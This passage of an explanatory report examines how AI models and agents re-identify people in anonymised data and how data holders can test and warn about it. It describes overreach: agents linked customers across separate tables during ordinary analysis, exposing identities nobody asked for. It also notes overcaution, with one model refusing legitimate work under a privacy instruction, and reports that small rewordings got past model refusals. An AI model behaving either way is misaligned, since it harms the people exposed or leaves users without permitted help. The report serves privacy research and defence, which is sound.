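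Success also depends on how many people the attacker has to search. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) present a formula in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* that uses small tests to predict the success rate in larger groups. It has two parameters, one for how much information the attacker has on average and one for how many people have rare details. If a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula predicts about 21% in a group of 10,000. A technique can therefore look far more dangerous in a small test than it would be in a city.

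Other identification techniques lose much less accuracy as the dataset grows. The formula predicts that one face-recognition system would pick the right person from one photo 62% of the time among everyone on Earth, though this extrapolates very far from a test with a million faces. *Expanding the attack surface* found that a machine-learning attack on location and grocery-shopping records also lost accuracy only slowly as the dataset grew.

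The formula's errors averaged about 5 percentage points for exact matching when the real group was ten times larger than the tested one, and about 10 points for machine-learning techniques. Simpler curves did worse, including a straight line against the logarithm of the group's size. Lermen and colleagues fitted that kind of line to their Hacker News results, which is another reason to distrust its forecast for 100 million accounts. The formula is also limited because it describes a particular technique, not the best one available. The researchers who developed it expected recognition by writing style to fail in large populations, based on a program tested on 500 authors. But newer language models have identified who wrote thousands of peer reviews without a list of suspects.

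A low average re-identification rate doesn't make a release safe either. If an attack identifies 5% of the people in a table, those people lose their privacy even though the other 95% remain unidentified.

### What AI adds

Most of the failures above don't need AI. A person can see that four rows all list cancer, compare two lists of diagnoses or notice that the edX columns together identify people. No AI model can separate four rows whose quasi-identifiers are identical, but AI can make approximate matching easier and find more outside information to match against.

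Ko and colleagues tested the matching part by rerunning the Netflix attack with AI agents. They took random pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave the agents a few of one person's ratings, with some stars changed by one and dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agents could write and run code but had no web access, and their instructions simply told them in plain language what to compare. The table shows how often they picked the right subscriber:

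| Ratings known to the attacker | Narayanan and Shmatikov's method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With six or more ratings, the original method was already almost perfect, so AI added little. With only two, GPT-5 did much better than the original method. Claude 4.5 often did not narrow the candidates to one person, and its results with two ratings varied a lot between pools. More importantly, nobody had to design an algorithm. However, the pools were far smaller than the real release and always included the right person.

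Ko and colleagues tested the search for outside information on logs that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames. They chose 40 search histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for their own names. In 10 of the 40, a Gemini agent with web access named a specific person and the researchers could support the match with public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, the 25% rate can't be applied to the rest of the logs. But coarsening a table's columns doesn't protect text like this, just as entity masking didn't protect most of the interview transcripts that Wen and Li tested.

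In another experiment, the agents received two small invented tables, one anonymous and one that identified people, with exactly one person in both. Some requests were ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Others asked the agent to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. Each figure below is the share of 60 cases in which the agent linked the right person:

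| Model | Ordinary analysis | Ordinary analysis, told to protect privacy | Asked to find a customer | Asked to find a customer, told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 72% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 85% | 2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 98% | 3% |

An analyst who only wanted to know about spending could therefore end up with a customer's identity in the output. This matters for companies that keep two datasets apart by policy, since an agent with access to both may combine them anyway.

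The instruction to protect privacy worked well, but the agents' scores on ordinary tasks fell by 5 to 10 points out of 100. When the request named a customer, Claude 4.5's score fell from 99 to 45 because it also refused legitimate work. The tables had only ten rows each, and the shared columns contained values chosen to be distinctive. If the data holder had coarsened those columns until several rows fitted each person, the agents couldn't have made a unique match. The experiment therefore tends to support k-anonymity over simply deleting names.

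### The practitioners' reply

People who anonymise data for a living often think that researchers exaggerate the danger. As Cohen summarises their case, the attacked datasets were badly prepared, the attackers were highly skilled, and nobody has broken a dataset that experts prepared under strict rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* calls Sweeney's work important but denies that it is "an indictment of de-identification".

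Some evidence supports them. Golle's figures show that replacing birth dates with birth years prevents most matching that also uses postcode and sex. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether public photos could be matched to DNA records and found that the average risk was low in practice. Careful data holders also test their own releases. For *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, a programmer who hadn't worked on the anonymisation wrote a simulated attack on health insurance claims, and the team ran it 10,000 times to estimate the risk of re-identification.

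Demonstrations also choose easy targets. Cohen picked the 135 edX students who would be easiest to recognise and identified only three, so 2% overestimates the average student's risk from that attack. But the search was done by hand, with a basic LinkedIn account that couldn't open many profiles. A data holder who promises anonymity also usually promises it to everyone in the table, including the people who are easiest to recognise.

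Experts in privacy and statistics oversaw the edX release, so its failure is evidence against the claim that only badly prepared datasets fail. It was already doubtful that attackers need rare skills when Cohen used a LinkedIn subscription, and the agents used by Ko and colleagues make it more doubtful. The rarity of known cases is harder to interpret, because researchers publish their successes, while a stalker or an insurer who identifies somebody has good reason not to.

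The practitioners are probably right that a stranger can identify few people in a table with a handful of well-coarsened columns. Their claim is weaker if the table is public, because the holder can't withdraw it when another organisation releases an overlapping table.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a data holder publishes. The holder adds random noise to the results. Let M be the procedure that produces them, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

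Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a person's true record as with a different one.

Suppose 40 of a hospital's patients have HIV. To publish that count with ε = 0.5, the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The noise averages 2 in size and stays below 6 about 95% of the time, so the hospital might publish 43. If the worker from the earlier example didn't have HIV, the true count would be 39, and 43 would be nearly as likely. If an employer had thought there was a 10% chance that the worker had HIV, their estimate after seeing the published count would be between about 6% and 15%, even if they knew every other patient's diagnosis.

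The limit holds however skilled the attacker is. Anything an attacker does with the published result, including running an AI model that doesn't exist yet, is a calculation f on that result. The calculation reaches a given conclusion only when the result falls in the set of results that f turns into that conclusion. The inequality already covers every set S, so f's conclusions obey the same limit, with the same ε. Outside information can change the 10% that the employer started with, but not the factor of 1.65.

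Under differential privacy, overlapping releases weaken the protection by at most a known amount. If two hospitals each publish with ε = 0.5, their combined ε is at most 1, and the employer's estimate can rise from 10% to about 23%. With the two k-anonymous tables, the employer became certain. Ganta and colleagues proved that some looser versions of differential privacy also hold up regardless of what outside information an attacker has.

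The limit applies only to what a person's own record adds. If a study shows that most workers in a certain job have hearing loss, an employer can guess that a particular worker has it too, whether or not that worker took part. The limit also doesn't cover anything the person has posted elsewhere.

An error of up to 6 hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it makes a count of 3 patients in a village useless. Each further question about the same patients weakens the protection. If the hospital wants to answer 100 questions with a total ε of 0.5, each gets 0.005, and the average error with this simple method rises from 2 to 200. A holder can avoid this by choosing a larger ε, but at ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. The label "differentially private" therefore means little unless the holder also states ε.

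Differential privacy is also harder to use. As Cohen notes, its users give up rows that correspond to real people, and those rows are much of the appeal of k-anonymous tables. Researchers can't look through patients' records for mistakes or odd cases, and they have to decide in advance what to count. A holder can generate artificial rows from the noisy results, but those rows preserve only the patterns the holder chose to measure. A study of a rare disease usually needs the real rows, so the hospital has to protect its patients by controlling who can see the data.

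## Who can find out that a precaution has failed

A hospital that keeps patient records on its own system can see who opens them. Once it publishes some of them, it may be able to count the downloads, but it can't see what an attacker does with the file on another computer or in a chat with an AI model.

The AI developer may have a log of the attacker's chat, and a search company may have received unusual queries, but neither knows that the person being identified was trying to stay hidden. The victim sees only the consequences, so someone who loses a job after criticising their employer under a pseudonym can't tell whether a model identified them from their writing, a colleague talked or a manager guessed. Sometimes nobody intends an attack, as when the agents that Ko and colleagues tested linked customers across two tables during ordinary analysis.

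Complaints and incident reports will therefore miss most of these failures. Finding them requires deliberate testing, and the organisations best placed to do it often have reasons not to.

### What developers can see

Developers are best placed to detect attacks that use their own models. They can test what a model can infer before releasing it and study what people ask it to do afterwards. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took de-identified conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and automatically labelled the new replies to estimate how often the model would behave unsafely. A developer could use the same method to estimate how often people ask a model to locate a photo or name an author.

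That estimate would be hard to interpret, because a woman checking whether her own photo gives away her address may send the same request as a stalker who has copied the photo. Developers also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Protecting users' privacy makes the logs less informative too. OpenAI removes personal information from the user conversations it uses to test its GPT-Live voice models, probably including the names that would show whether an identification was correct.

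A developer also has little to gain from publishing evidence that its model defeats a privacy precaution. Customers like a model that can work out where a photo was taken, and a published score could help stalkers choose a model. A developer that knows its model can identify people will face questions about what it owes them. The risk of helping stalkers is the weakest of these reasons, since outside researchers already publish such scores.

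### What system cards test

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its safety tests. Five cards from 2025 and 2026 show what these tests cover: OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for an agent that searches the web and writes reports; OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026).

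| Model | Date of card | Closest test to privacy inference | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2025 | Requests for personal data | Whether answers follow OpenAI's policy |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Requests to identify people in photos | How often the model refuses |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Conversations about tracking and surveillance | How the model handles harmful requests |
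| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Disallowed requests that include images | Whether the response is safe |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Requests that break Anthropic's usage policy | How the model handles harmful requests |

None of these scores shows how well a model can work out where a photo was taken, recognise a face, name an author or link a pseudonymous account to a person. The Fable 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long and has no heading for any of these four abilities.

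The deep research card comes closest. In it, OpenAI warns that scattered facts can combine into "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. OpenAI tested the agent on 55 handwritten requests and 200 generated ones. On the handwritten requests, the released agent scored 0.96, or about 2 failures, and a version labelled "rails free" scored 0.69, or about 17 failures. These scores suggest that the safeguards worked on those requests, but they don't measure how much the agent could find out about an ordinary person when a request got past them.

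The face test has the same limitation. OpenAI describes it as a study of the models' "ability to identify people in photos", but the score counts refusals. When testers tried to get around the refusals, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and the older o1 0.77. OpenAI's safety tests for o3 did not include working out where photos were taken, although o3 did well at this in *Doxing via the Lens*.

OpenAI measures something close to profiling, but it treats a high score as good. Its PersonQA test uses factual questions about people to measure how often a model invents answers. The deep research agent answered 86% correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. That improvement helps someone asking about a film star, but the same skill would also help a stalker looking for information about a private person.

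For biological weapons, Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version of its models, without the training that makes them refuse, to find out what they can do. It could test re-identification the same way. Anthropic already measured two of the missing abilities in its 2026 work on tactical intelligence, in which models linked accounts across social media and located Twitter users from their posts. The tests are therefore feasible, and developers could include them in each new model's card.

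### Data holders and platforms

Unlike outside researchers, a data holder can often check an attacker's guesses against the right answers. A hospital that commissions an attack on its own data release, for example, can count exactly how many patients the attacker named correctly.

Good privacy practice can remove this advantage. The ICO tells organisations that anonymise data for their own use not to keep anything that would let them identify people, because the data would then be only pseudonymised. An archive that destroyed its list of interviewees for this reason can't check the results of a re-identification test on the real interviews.

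Holders also have a reason not to test their releases. If a test shows that people can be identified in data published as anonymous, the release counts as personal data under UK law, and the organisation has to deal with having published it. The ICO requires holders to document their decisions and keep them under review, but people in the data will rarely know whether they did. An organisation that can identify people in a dataset it has received must tell the provider. This may reveal some failures in data shared between companies and universities, but a stalker who identifies someone won't report it.

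Platforms can detect some of the preparation for an attack, such as a program copying thousands of profiles. They can't see what happens to the copies, and someone reading a single account looks like any other visitor. Facebook and Instagram, for example, keep the location data they remove from users' photos, so they could run very large tests of how often a model guesses the location correctly from the picture alone. But they would be experimenting on photos whose owners hadn't agreed to it, and a bad result might discourage people from posting.

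### Researchers and regulators

Academic researchers have found most of the failures known so far, partly because a bad result does not hurt them commercially. Governments can fund this work, as the UK AI Security Institute did for the project on photo location that Privacy International carried out with three universities.

Outsiders can't see how often people use a model to identify someone, and Privacy International notes that it is hard to understand how closed models infer a location. Researchers also can't ethically unmask people who are really hiding. Lermen and colleagues sensibly didn't publish their agent or its exact instructions, to prevent misuse, but this makes it harder for a hospital to repeat the test on its own data.

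Regulators can require organisations to explain themselves, but complaints are one of their main reasons to investigate, and people don't complain if they don't know that somebody has identified them. The ICO is still gathering information about AI agents. It published a report on them in January 2026, but states in it that the report isn't guidance, according to Inside Privacy. It has also promised workshops with industry on what agents can do, and is writing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

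### How to design a sound test

Suppose that in 2019 a hospital published 500 accounts by patients of their treatment, after staff replaced the names, places and dates. The hospital now wants to know whether the precaution still works.

The hospital should begin by writing down what it assumed in 2019 in a form that a test could contradict, such as "A stranger with only the text and the public internet would need more than a day to name a patient." That statement specifies the attacker, the information available and the effort required, whereas "The accounts are anonymous" is too vague to test.

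The testers then need targets whose identities they know. The hospital has its own records, but most researchers need a substitute. Desai and colleagues had private peer reviews, Wen and Li wrote fictional interviews, and Lermen and colleagues split one person's posts into two accounts. Each substitute distorts the result. Two halves of one account, for example, resemble each other more than two separate accounts kept by the same person would. The testers also have to remove what a careful person would have removed, which takes judgement. Wen and Li deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could keep it if the speaker only worked there.

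The attacker in the test should resemble a real one. For the hospital, that means at least a stranger using an AI agent with web search, and a relative or colleague who also knows roughly when the patient was ill. The testers should try several models, because an attacker can switch to another model if one refuses. They should check what the agent found as well as its final answer, since some of Wen and Li's models withheld a name they had already found.

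The candidate pool also needs many people who aren't in the data, because a small test can miss the wrong matches an employer would get by searching a whole workforce. If the hospital tests its attack on 500 people who were never patients and wrongly matches none of them, the true rate of wrong matches could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an employer who checked 1,000 workers, nearly all of whom had never written an account, would get about six wrong matches.

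Finally, the hospital should report recall at a fixed precision. Suppose the agent names someone for 120 of the 500 accounts and gives each name a confidence score:

| Names kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most confident | 48 | 96% | 9.6% |
| 80 most confident | 72 | 90% | 14.4% |
| All 120 | 90 | 75% | 18.0% |

The recall at 90% precision is 14.4%. Another model might name 300 people and get 105 right, which gives a higher recall of 21% but a precision of only 35%. That model could easily be less dangerous, because an attacker would have to discard most of the names. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model gets 72 of 80 names right, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 95%.

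Testers have to set the confidence threshold again for each new model. Wen and Li found that answers Gemini 3.1 Pro marked as high-confidence were right 44% of the time and those it marked as very high were right 97% of the time, while for the strongest models the two levels differed much less in accuracy. Results also depend on how much the model reasons. OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.6 as a curve across levels of reasoning effort, and privacy testers should do the same, since an attacker can choose the highest level.

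### The motivated intruder and AI agents

In the UK, data holders must use the ICO's motivated intruder test to assess whether apparently anonymous information could identify someone. The tribunal that hears appeals about access to public information uses it too. The holder imagines a reasonably competent intruder who wants to identify a person in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will make enquiries, such as asking people who know the person. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to prove a point. If the data is especially valuable, the holder should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

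The holder can run the test with its own staff, hire an outside organisation or do both. Outsiders may know about data sources and techniques that the staff have overlooked.

The ICO's guidance lists "generative AI chatbot tools" among the intruder's obvious sources of information. It doesn't make clear whether the intruder also has an agent that searches the web and checks its own answers. The guidance dates from spring 2025, according to Ashurst's *Data Bytes 57* (2025), and the ICO is reviewing it because of a change in the law that year.

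Holders should still assume that the intruder has an agent. UK law requires them to consider the cost and time of identification and the technology available, and the ICO says that a method counts for more as it becomes cheaper and more feasible. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost at most $4 per person. An ordinary intruder may be unable to build the attack that compared tens of thousands of accounts, but the simpler attack mostly relied on a commercial model with a search tool. Models sometimes refuse to help, but this is weak protection because small changes to a request got past the refusals.

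A better objection is that the ICO doesn't count the mere possibility of an educated guess as a data protection risk, even if the guess turns out to be right. It says the intruder needs "a degree of certainty" that the information is about one particular person, but it gives no figure. Names that are right 90% of the time seem to be more than guesses, while a 50% hit rate is debatable. A data holder that relied on this exception could also approve a release that leads attackers to the wrong people.

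### When to retest a 2019 release

The ICO advises data holders to review sensitive or frequently updated data more often than static data. It also advises them to reassess the risk when a new attack appears, when somebody releases a related dataset, when the purpose changes, and before they give new recipients access. In its example, a researcher asks a public authority for the same statistics every year. The authority releases them three times but refuses the fourth request because the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to identify them, and press reports have made more information public.

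The hospital's 500 accounts are static, so its main reason to retest is new attacks:

| Date | What changed | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The hospital publishes the accounts | Record its assumption and try to identify some of the patients |
| 2023 | GPT-4 fails to name people in Swiss court rulings without web access | Keep watching |
| 2024 | Researchers show that models can infer location, job and income from posts | Test a sample |
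| Early 2026 | Agents with web search identify interviewees for a few dollars or less each | Retest all 500 accounts |
| December 2026 | A model names the authors of thousands of peer reviews from the text alone | Retest, paying special attention to patients who publish under their own names |

Even if some of the accounts were identifiable, a small check in 2019 could easily have found none. Suppose that 3.4% were identifiable, the share of Anthropic's interviews for which Wen and Li found a match that held up across repeated runs. If staff had tried to identify 20 patients picked at random, there would have been about a 50% chance (0.966²⁰) that none of them was identifiable.

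At Lermen and colleagues' prices, a full test would cost $500 to $2,000. The hospital could run one every year. Whenever a much stronger model comes out, it could also test the 50 most recognisable accounts for $50 to $200. If the new model identifies any patients whom earlier models missed, the hospital should repeat the full test without waiting for the next annual one.

If the hospital had also published a k-anonymous table of admissions, that table would need a different schedule, because the main danger is an overlapping table from another organisation rather than a stronger model. The hospital should check regularly for such tables and reassess its own whenever it finds one.

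Retesting also creates risks. The agent's searches send details from the accounts to a search company, and the results form a list of identified patients, which is more sensitive than anything the hospital published. The AI company doesn't need the real names, because the hospital can check the agent's answers against its records on its own computers and then delete the list of matches.

The ICO considers it almost impossible to retract a public release. If a test shows afterwards that the precaution failed, the hospital can still take down its own copy, avoid publishing more accounts in the same form and find out which patients are exposed.

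### Testing your own posts

People can also start to check how exposed they are by asking a model to rate how much it knows about their name or username. Desai and colleagues found that this rating predicts whether the model can recognise the person's writing, and getting it doesn't require giving the model any private text. But someone who asks about their pseudonym from an account in their real name creates a record that connects the two. A low rating also doesn't show whether an agent could identify them from facts in their posts.

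A more direct test is to give the model a photo or an anonymous text and ask where it was taken or who wrote it. The company running the model then has the material alongside whatever it knows about the user's account. OpenAI's cards list information that users provide among the training data for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.6. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Someone who tests an anonymous complaint this way before sending it could therefore create the first record linking their name to its text.

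Testing a substitute is safer. A whistleblower could write about a harmless subject in the same style and at the same length, and someone worried about a photo of their home could use one of a similar street. This works for style and scenery but not for facts, which may identify the whistleblower. Running an open-weight model on a home computer keeps the real text private, but the open-weight model in Desai and colleagues' comparison identified far fewer authors than the best closed models, so such a model's failure to identify the writer would prove little.

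Asking a model once who wrote a text doesn't settle whether it can identify the author. A correct name could be a lucky guess, so it is worth repeating the question in a new chat, with memory off and without mentioning who you are. A wrong name or a refusal shows only that one model failed on one text. Someone who has posted for ten years would need to test all their posts together, and the result could change with the next model.

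## How to warn the people affected

Few people will test their own posts unless they already suspect that a model could infer something from them. How much explanation a warning needs depends on what people already expect.

### What people expect

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US adults four short online comments each and asked which personal facts a language model could infer from them. The comments were synthetic, and each revealed one of eight facts, such as the author's age, job or income. Participants recognised the right fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with jobs (21%). People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

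Participants also made the opposite mistake and expected models to infer facts that the comments didn't reveal. Between 5% and 57% of them did this, depending on the comment and the fact. A warning that only makes people more alarmed would correct the first mistake but make this one worse.

After the researchers revealed what a model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they saw, and 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Participants hadn't written the comments themselves, which may have made the risk seem remote.

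Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built software that drew 215 inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. The users were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. These are small samples, but surprise seems to be part of the harm, so telling people early what a model can infer might reduce their distress later, even if they change nothing.

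Users' comfort also depended on who received the inference. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using it (3.75) but much less comfortable with advertisers doing so (2.58). They would presumably be even less comfortable with stalkers or employers, whom the study didn't cover.

People seem to have a similar blind spot with photos. *VeilLens* showed 25 people examples of what a model could infer, mostly about location. On average, they rated their earlier awareness of such inferences at 4.6 out of 7, but their surprise at 4.8. The volunteers who read AI-written dossiers on themselves were often surprised too. Many people seem to know that AI can work things out about them without knowing which details give them away.

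### Warnings about posts and chatbot messages

A warning given before sharing can change what a person shares. Once the material is public, the person can only delete it, edit it or prepare for the consequences. Researchers have mostly tested warnings given before sharing.

Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, tested a detector that Dou and colleagues had built to highlight personal details in Reddit posts. They ran it on two posts by each of 21 users and discussed every highlight with the user who wrote the post. Of the 851 highlighted passages, the users agreed that 58% revealed something risky but chose to change only 15%. They left 72% of the passages they agreed were risky unchanged.

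The users mostly had good reasons for keeping highlighted details, which they rated as especially important to the meaning of the post. Some highlights marked facts that the user had already falsified to stay anonymous, or a location in a forum about that place. Still, 17 of the 21 users wanted to use the detector again or would recommend it. The researchers didn't attack the edited posts, so the study doesn't show whether the changes made anyone harder to identify.

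People often paste personal details into chatbot messages without noticing them. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students tasks such as searching a lease and drafting emails, without mentioning privacy. In the first session, none of them replaced or disguised a personal detail, and only one tried leaving some out. In the second, pressing send opened a panel that listed names, addresses and similar details, with buttons to remove each one, replace it with a fake or make it vaguer. Three students then protected everything on the list, five protected some of it and two sent it all unchanged.

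The researchers had deliberately made the panel miss some sensitive details, such as bank account and insurance numbers. Four students noticed such details or knew there might be more, but did nothing. Only one student looked for what the panel had missed. People may therefore assume that a detail is safe if it has no warning.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *Rescriber*, a browser extension that highlights personal information before a person sends it to ChatGPT. It can swap a name for a placeholder or an exact address for "near Central Park", and it puts the original details back into ChatGPT's reply on the user's screen. One version runs on the user's computer, so the text doesn't have to go to another company for checking. In a study of 12 people, both that version and one based on a larger online model reduced needless disclosure in every prompt tested.

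Rescriber is much less effective against inference, which its developers didn't design it to prevent. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could still infer the hidden fact after people or tools had rewritten the comments. The participants' own rewrites blocked the inference 28% of the time, and ChatGPT's 50%. Rescriber found something to change in only 78% of the comments. Among those, its placeholders blocked 24% of inferences and its vaguer wording 12%.

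The participants had an advantage because the researchers had told them which fact to hide. If writers notice the risk 48% of the time and then fix it 28% of the time, they would protect only about 13% of risky comments (0.48 × 0.28), assuming the two rates are unrelated.

What people changed mattered more than how much they changed. The researchers classified 124 of the rewrites, and some used more than one method. The examples below are invented:

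| Method | "My MBA opened doors" becomes | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "Doing an MBA really paid off" | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | "It opened doors" | 33% | 63% |
| Generalising | "My degree opened doors" | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | "Something I once studied may have opened doors" | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false details | "My nursing diploma opened doors" | 10% | 58% |

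The last column is useful only for comparing methods. It overstates how often each method would normally work, because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The bottom two rows also rest on only 12 to 14 rewrites each. Even so, the most popular method clearly did worst, because it often left the revealing fact in place.

These results suggest that a useful writing aid should try to infer private facts from the draft, show the writer which words made that possible, and try again after the edit, rather than only highlight names. Staab and colleagues' adversarial anonymisation already works this way, although they designed it to rewrite texts automatically.

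### Warnings about photos

*Imago Obscura* (2025) applies the idea of a writing aid to pictures. Users describe what they want to share and what worries them, and the tool marks risky details and offers to blur, remove or replace them. In the study, 15 people each brought two photos they had posted and two they had held back for privacy reasons. After they used the tool, the risk they perceived in the photos they had held back fell by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale, while it hardly changed for the photos they had already posted.

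That result offers limited reassurance because the study measured how safe people felt, not whether a model could still locate the photos. In a separate test, the tool correctly identified sensitive objects about 70% of the time. Someone who had sensibly kept a photo private could therefore fix the obvious problems, miss the rest and post it.

VeilLens lists the location clues in a photo, lets the owner choose how precise a location to reveal, edits the clues and then has a model look for any that remain. Its tests included an attack in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to locate 500 street images from European cities. Gemini placed 40.2% of them within 500 metres before the edits and 14.6% afterwards. The share it placed within 10 km fell from 74.4% to 36.4%, so the edits often failed to hide the city.

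Checking again after each edit made the photos much harder to locate. In a test on 100 of the images, a model placed 29% within 1 km of their true location before editing, 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. Software made these edits, and the protection would be weaker if an owner rejected some to keep a favourite view. The tool also sends the original photo to an outside AI company, as do some of the photo defences described earlier.

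### What makes a warning work

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports research showing that people stop paying attention to security warnings that are frequent or vague. Warnings that interrupt people more may work better, but they are more annoying. With the tools above, people also act more readily when the fix takes one click. One of Nezhad and colleagues' students said they wouldn't normally remove personal details but did so because the panel made it easy.

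A warning has to come before others see the post, while people can still reconsider. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) describes a proposed Facebook pop-up that would show people how many others could see a post, perhaps with pictures of some of them. Krsek and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Facebook users had ten seconds to cancel a post.

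Suppose that a father is about to post a photo of his daughter's new bicycle outside their home. His phone has removed the coordinates, but a bus stop sign and a church tower are visible behind the bicycle. An app could show him this warning:

> Your photo may contain sensitive information. Please consider your privacy before posting.

Or it could show him this one:

> Someone could probably work out which street this is, even without the location data. The clearest clues are the bus stop sign and the church tower. If this is your home, you could crop the photo to the bicycle or share it only with friends. Cropping makes the street harder to find but may not hide it completely.
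>
> Crop · Share with friends only · Post as it is

The vague warning could appear on any photo, so it tells the father nothing about this one, and he will soon stop reading such warnings. The usable warning gives him a reason to act, two clues he can check and two ways to reduce the risk. The phrase "If this is your home" matters because the same clues would be harmless in a photo of a hotel, and the app can't always distinguish the two. The last sentence of the warning should keep him from assuming that cropping the photo has removed the risk.

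The usable warning also leaves out the street name, because the app can't be sure that the person uploading a photo owns it, and a stalker could use the warning to find someone else's home. Chatbots may give the stalker the location anyway, but a privacy tool shouldn't make it easier to find.

### Too many warnings

Elangovan and colleagues studied 45 people's everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude over two weeks. A browser extension checked each reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and mishandled private information. It recorded problems silently in the first week and warned users about them in the second, when it flagged 44% of replies.

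Of 45 users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. But they challenged, checked or asked for sources after only 10.8% of flagged replies in the second week, when the flags were visible, compared with 8.7% in the first week, when the flags were hidden. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the warnings weren't about privacy. Users rated 18 privacy warnings and found only 8 of them helpful.

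Some people trusted the chatbot more because of the extension. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That comfort was partly misplaced, because in tests the extension agreed with a human reviewer on whether a conversation contained a problem only 75% of the time.

If a tool warns about everything, people stop reading the warnings, but if it warns rarely, they may assume they are safe when no warning appears. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred a tool that catches everything, even if it raises some false alarms. They used it only briefly, though, and people might feel differently after months of false alarms.

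The best compromise is probably to interrupt people only when the inference is likely to succeed and could do real harm, and to state plainly what the tool doesn't check. The father should get a warning about his home but not about every holiday photo. People should also be able to turn warnings off for some kinds of posts. *GeoCloak* (2026) notes that some people want others to know where their photos come from, including users of OpenBenches, a site that collects photos and locations of benches. Critics have complained that removing location data by default overrides that choice.

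### Warnings that silence people

People often have to reveal something personal to get help. Krsek and colleagues give the example of Reddit communities for people with Cushing's syndrome and Marfan syndrome, whose members have found and treated medical problems earlier because they discussed them there. A frightening warning could stop someone with worrying symptoms from asking for help, which may be more dangerous than the small chance of being identified.

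Elangovan and colleagues found that a few participants cut down on personal or high-stakes uses of chatbots, and one "stopped putting so much emotion" into their messages. Some of this caution may be good, since chatbots can give bad medical advice. But neither this study nor the shorter ones can show whether anyone went without help as a result. Privacy International warns more broadly that people may avoid speaking publicly or joining protests because a photo might reveal where they were.

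A warning to someone who wants help should explain how to ask for it more safely. A person with symptoms of Marfan syndrome usually needs to give their symptoms and rough age, but not their employer, town or hospital. They could also ask from a separate account.

It would also help to tell people how much a particular detail matters. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) studies how to show Reddit users AI estimates of their risk of re-identification. Such an estimate could show Marta, the invented engineer, that mentioning her doctorate, on top of Leeds and her old job in games, would probably make her the only person on her forum who fits all three. The estimate would have to take her earlier posts into account. Highlighting the word "doctorate" wouldn't explain why it matters more than her other details.

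### Material that is already public

A useful warning about old material is harder to write because the person can't undo the sharing. The warning should make clear whether somebody has identified the person or only could. Someone who has been identified may need to take urgent steps at home or at work, while someone who is only identifiable usually has time to think.

The warning should list the most useful steps first. For someone with a public photo collection, the first step may be to remove old pictures that still have coordinates attached, since those can help a model locate newer ones. For someone with a pseudonymous account, it may be to delete the posts that connect the account to their job or town.

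If an archive has the original of an old post, editing that post alone can show anyone who compares the two versions which detail the author wanted to hide. Deleting many posts at once reveals less, but it also destroys conversations that other people may value.

If the material has spread too widely to remove, the people affected may only be able to prepare for the consequences. Someone who expects their employer to discover their pseudonymous blog could speak to a union or a lawyer first. Someone a model has wrongly named as the author of a post could collect evidence that they didn't write it.

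### People who are hard to reach

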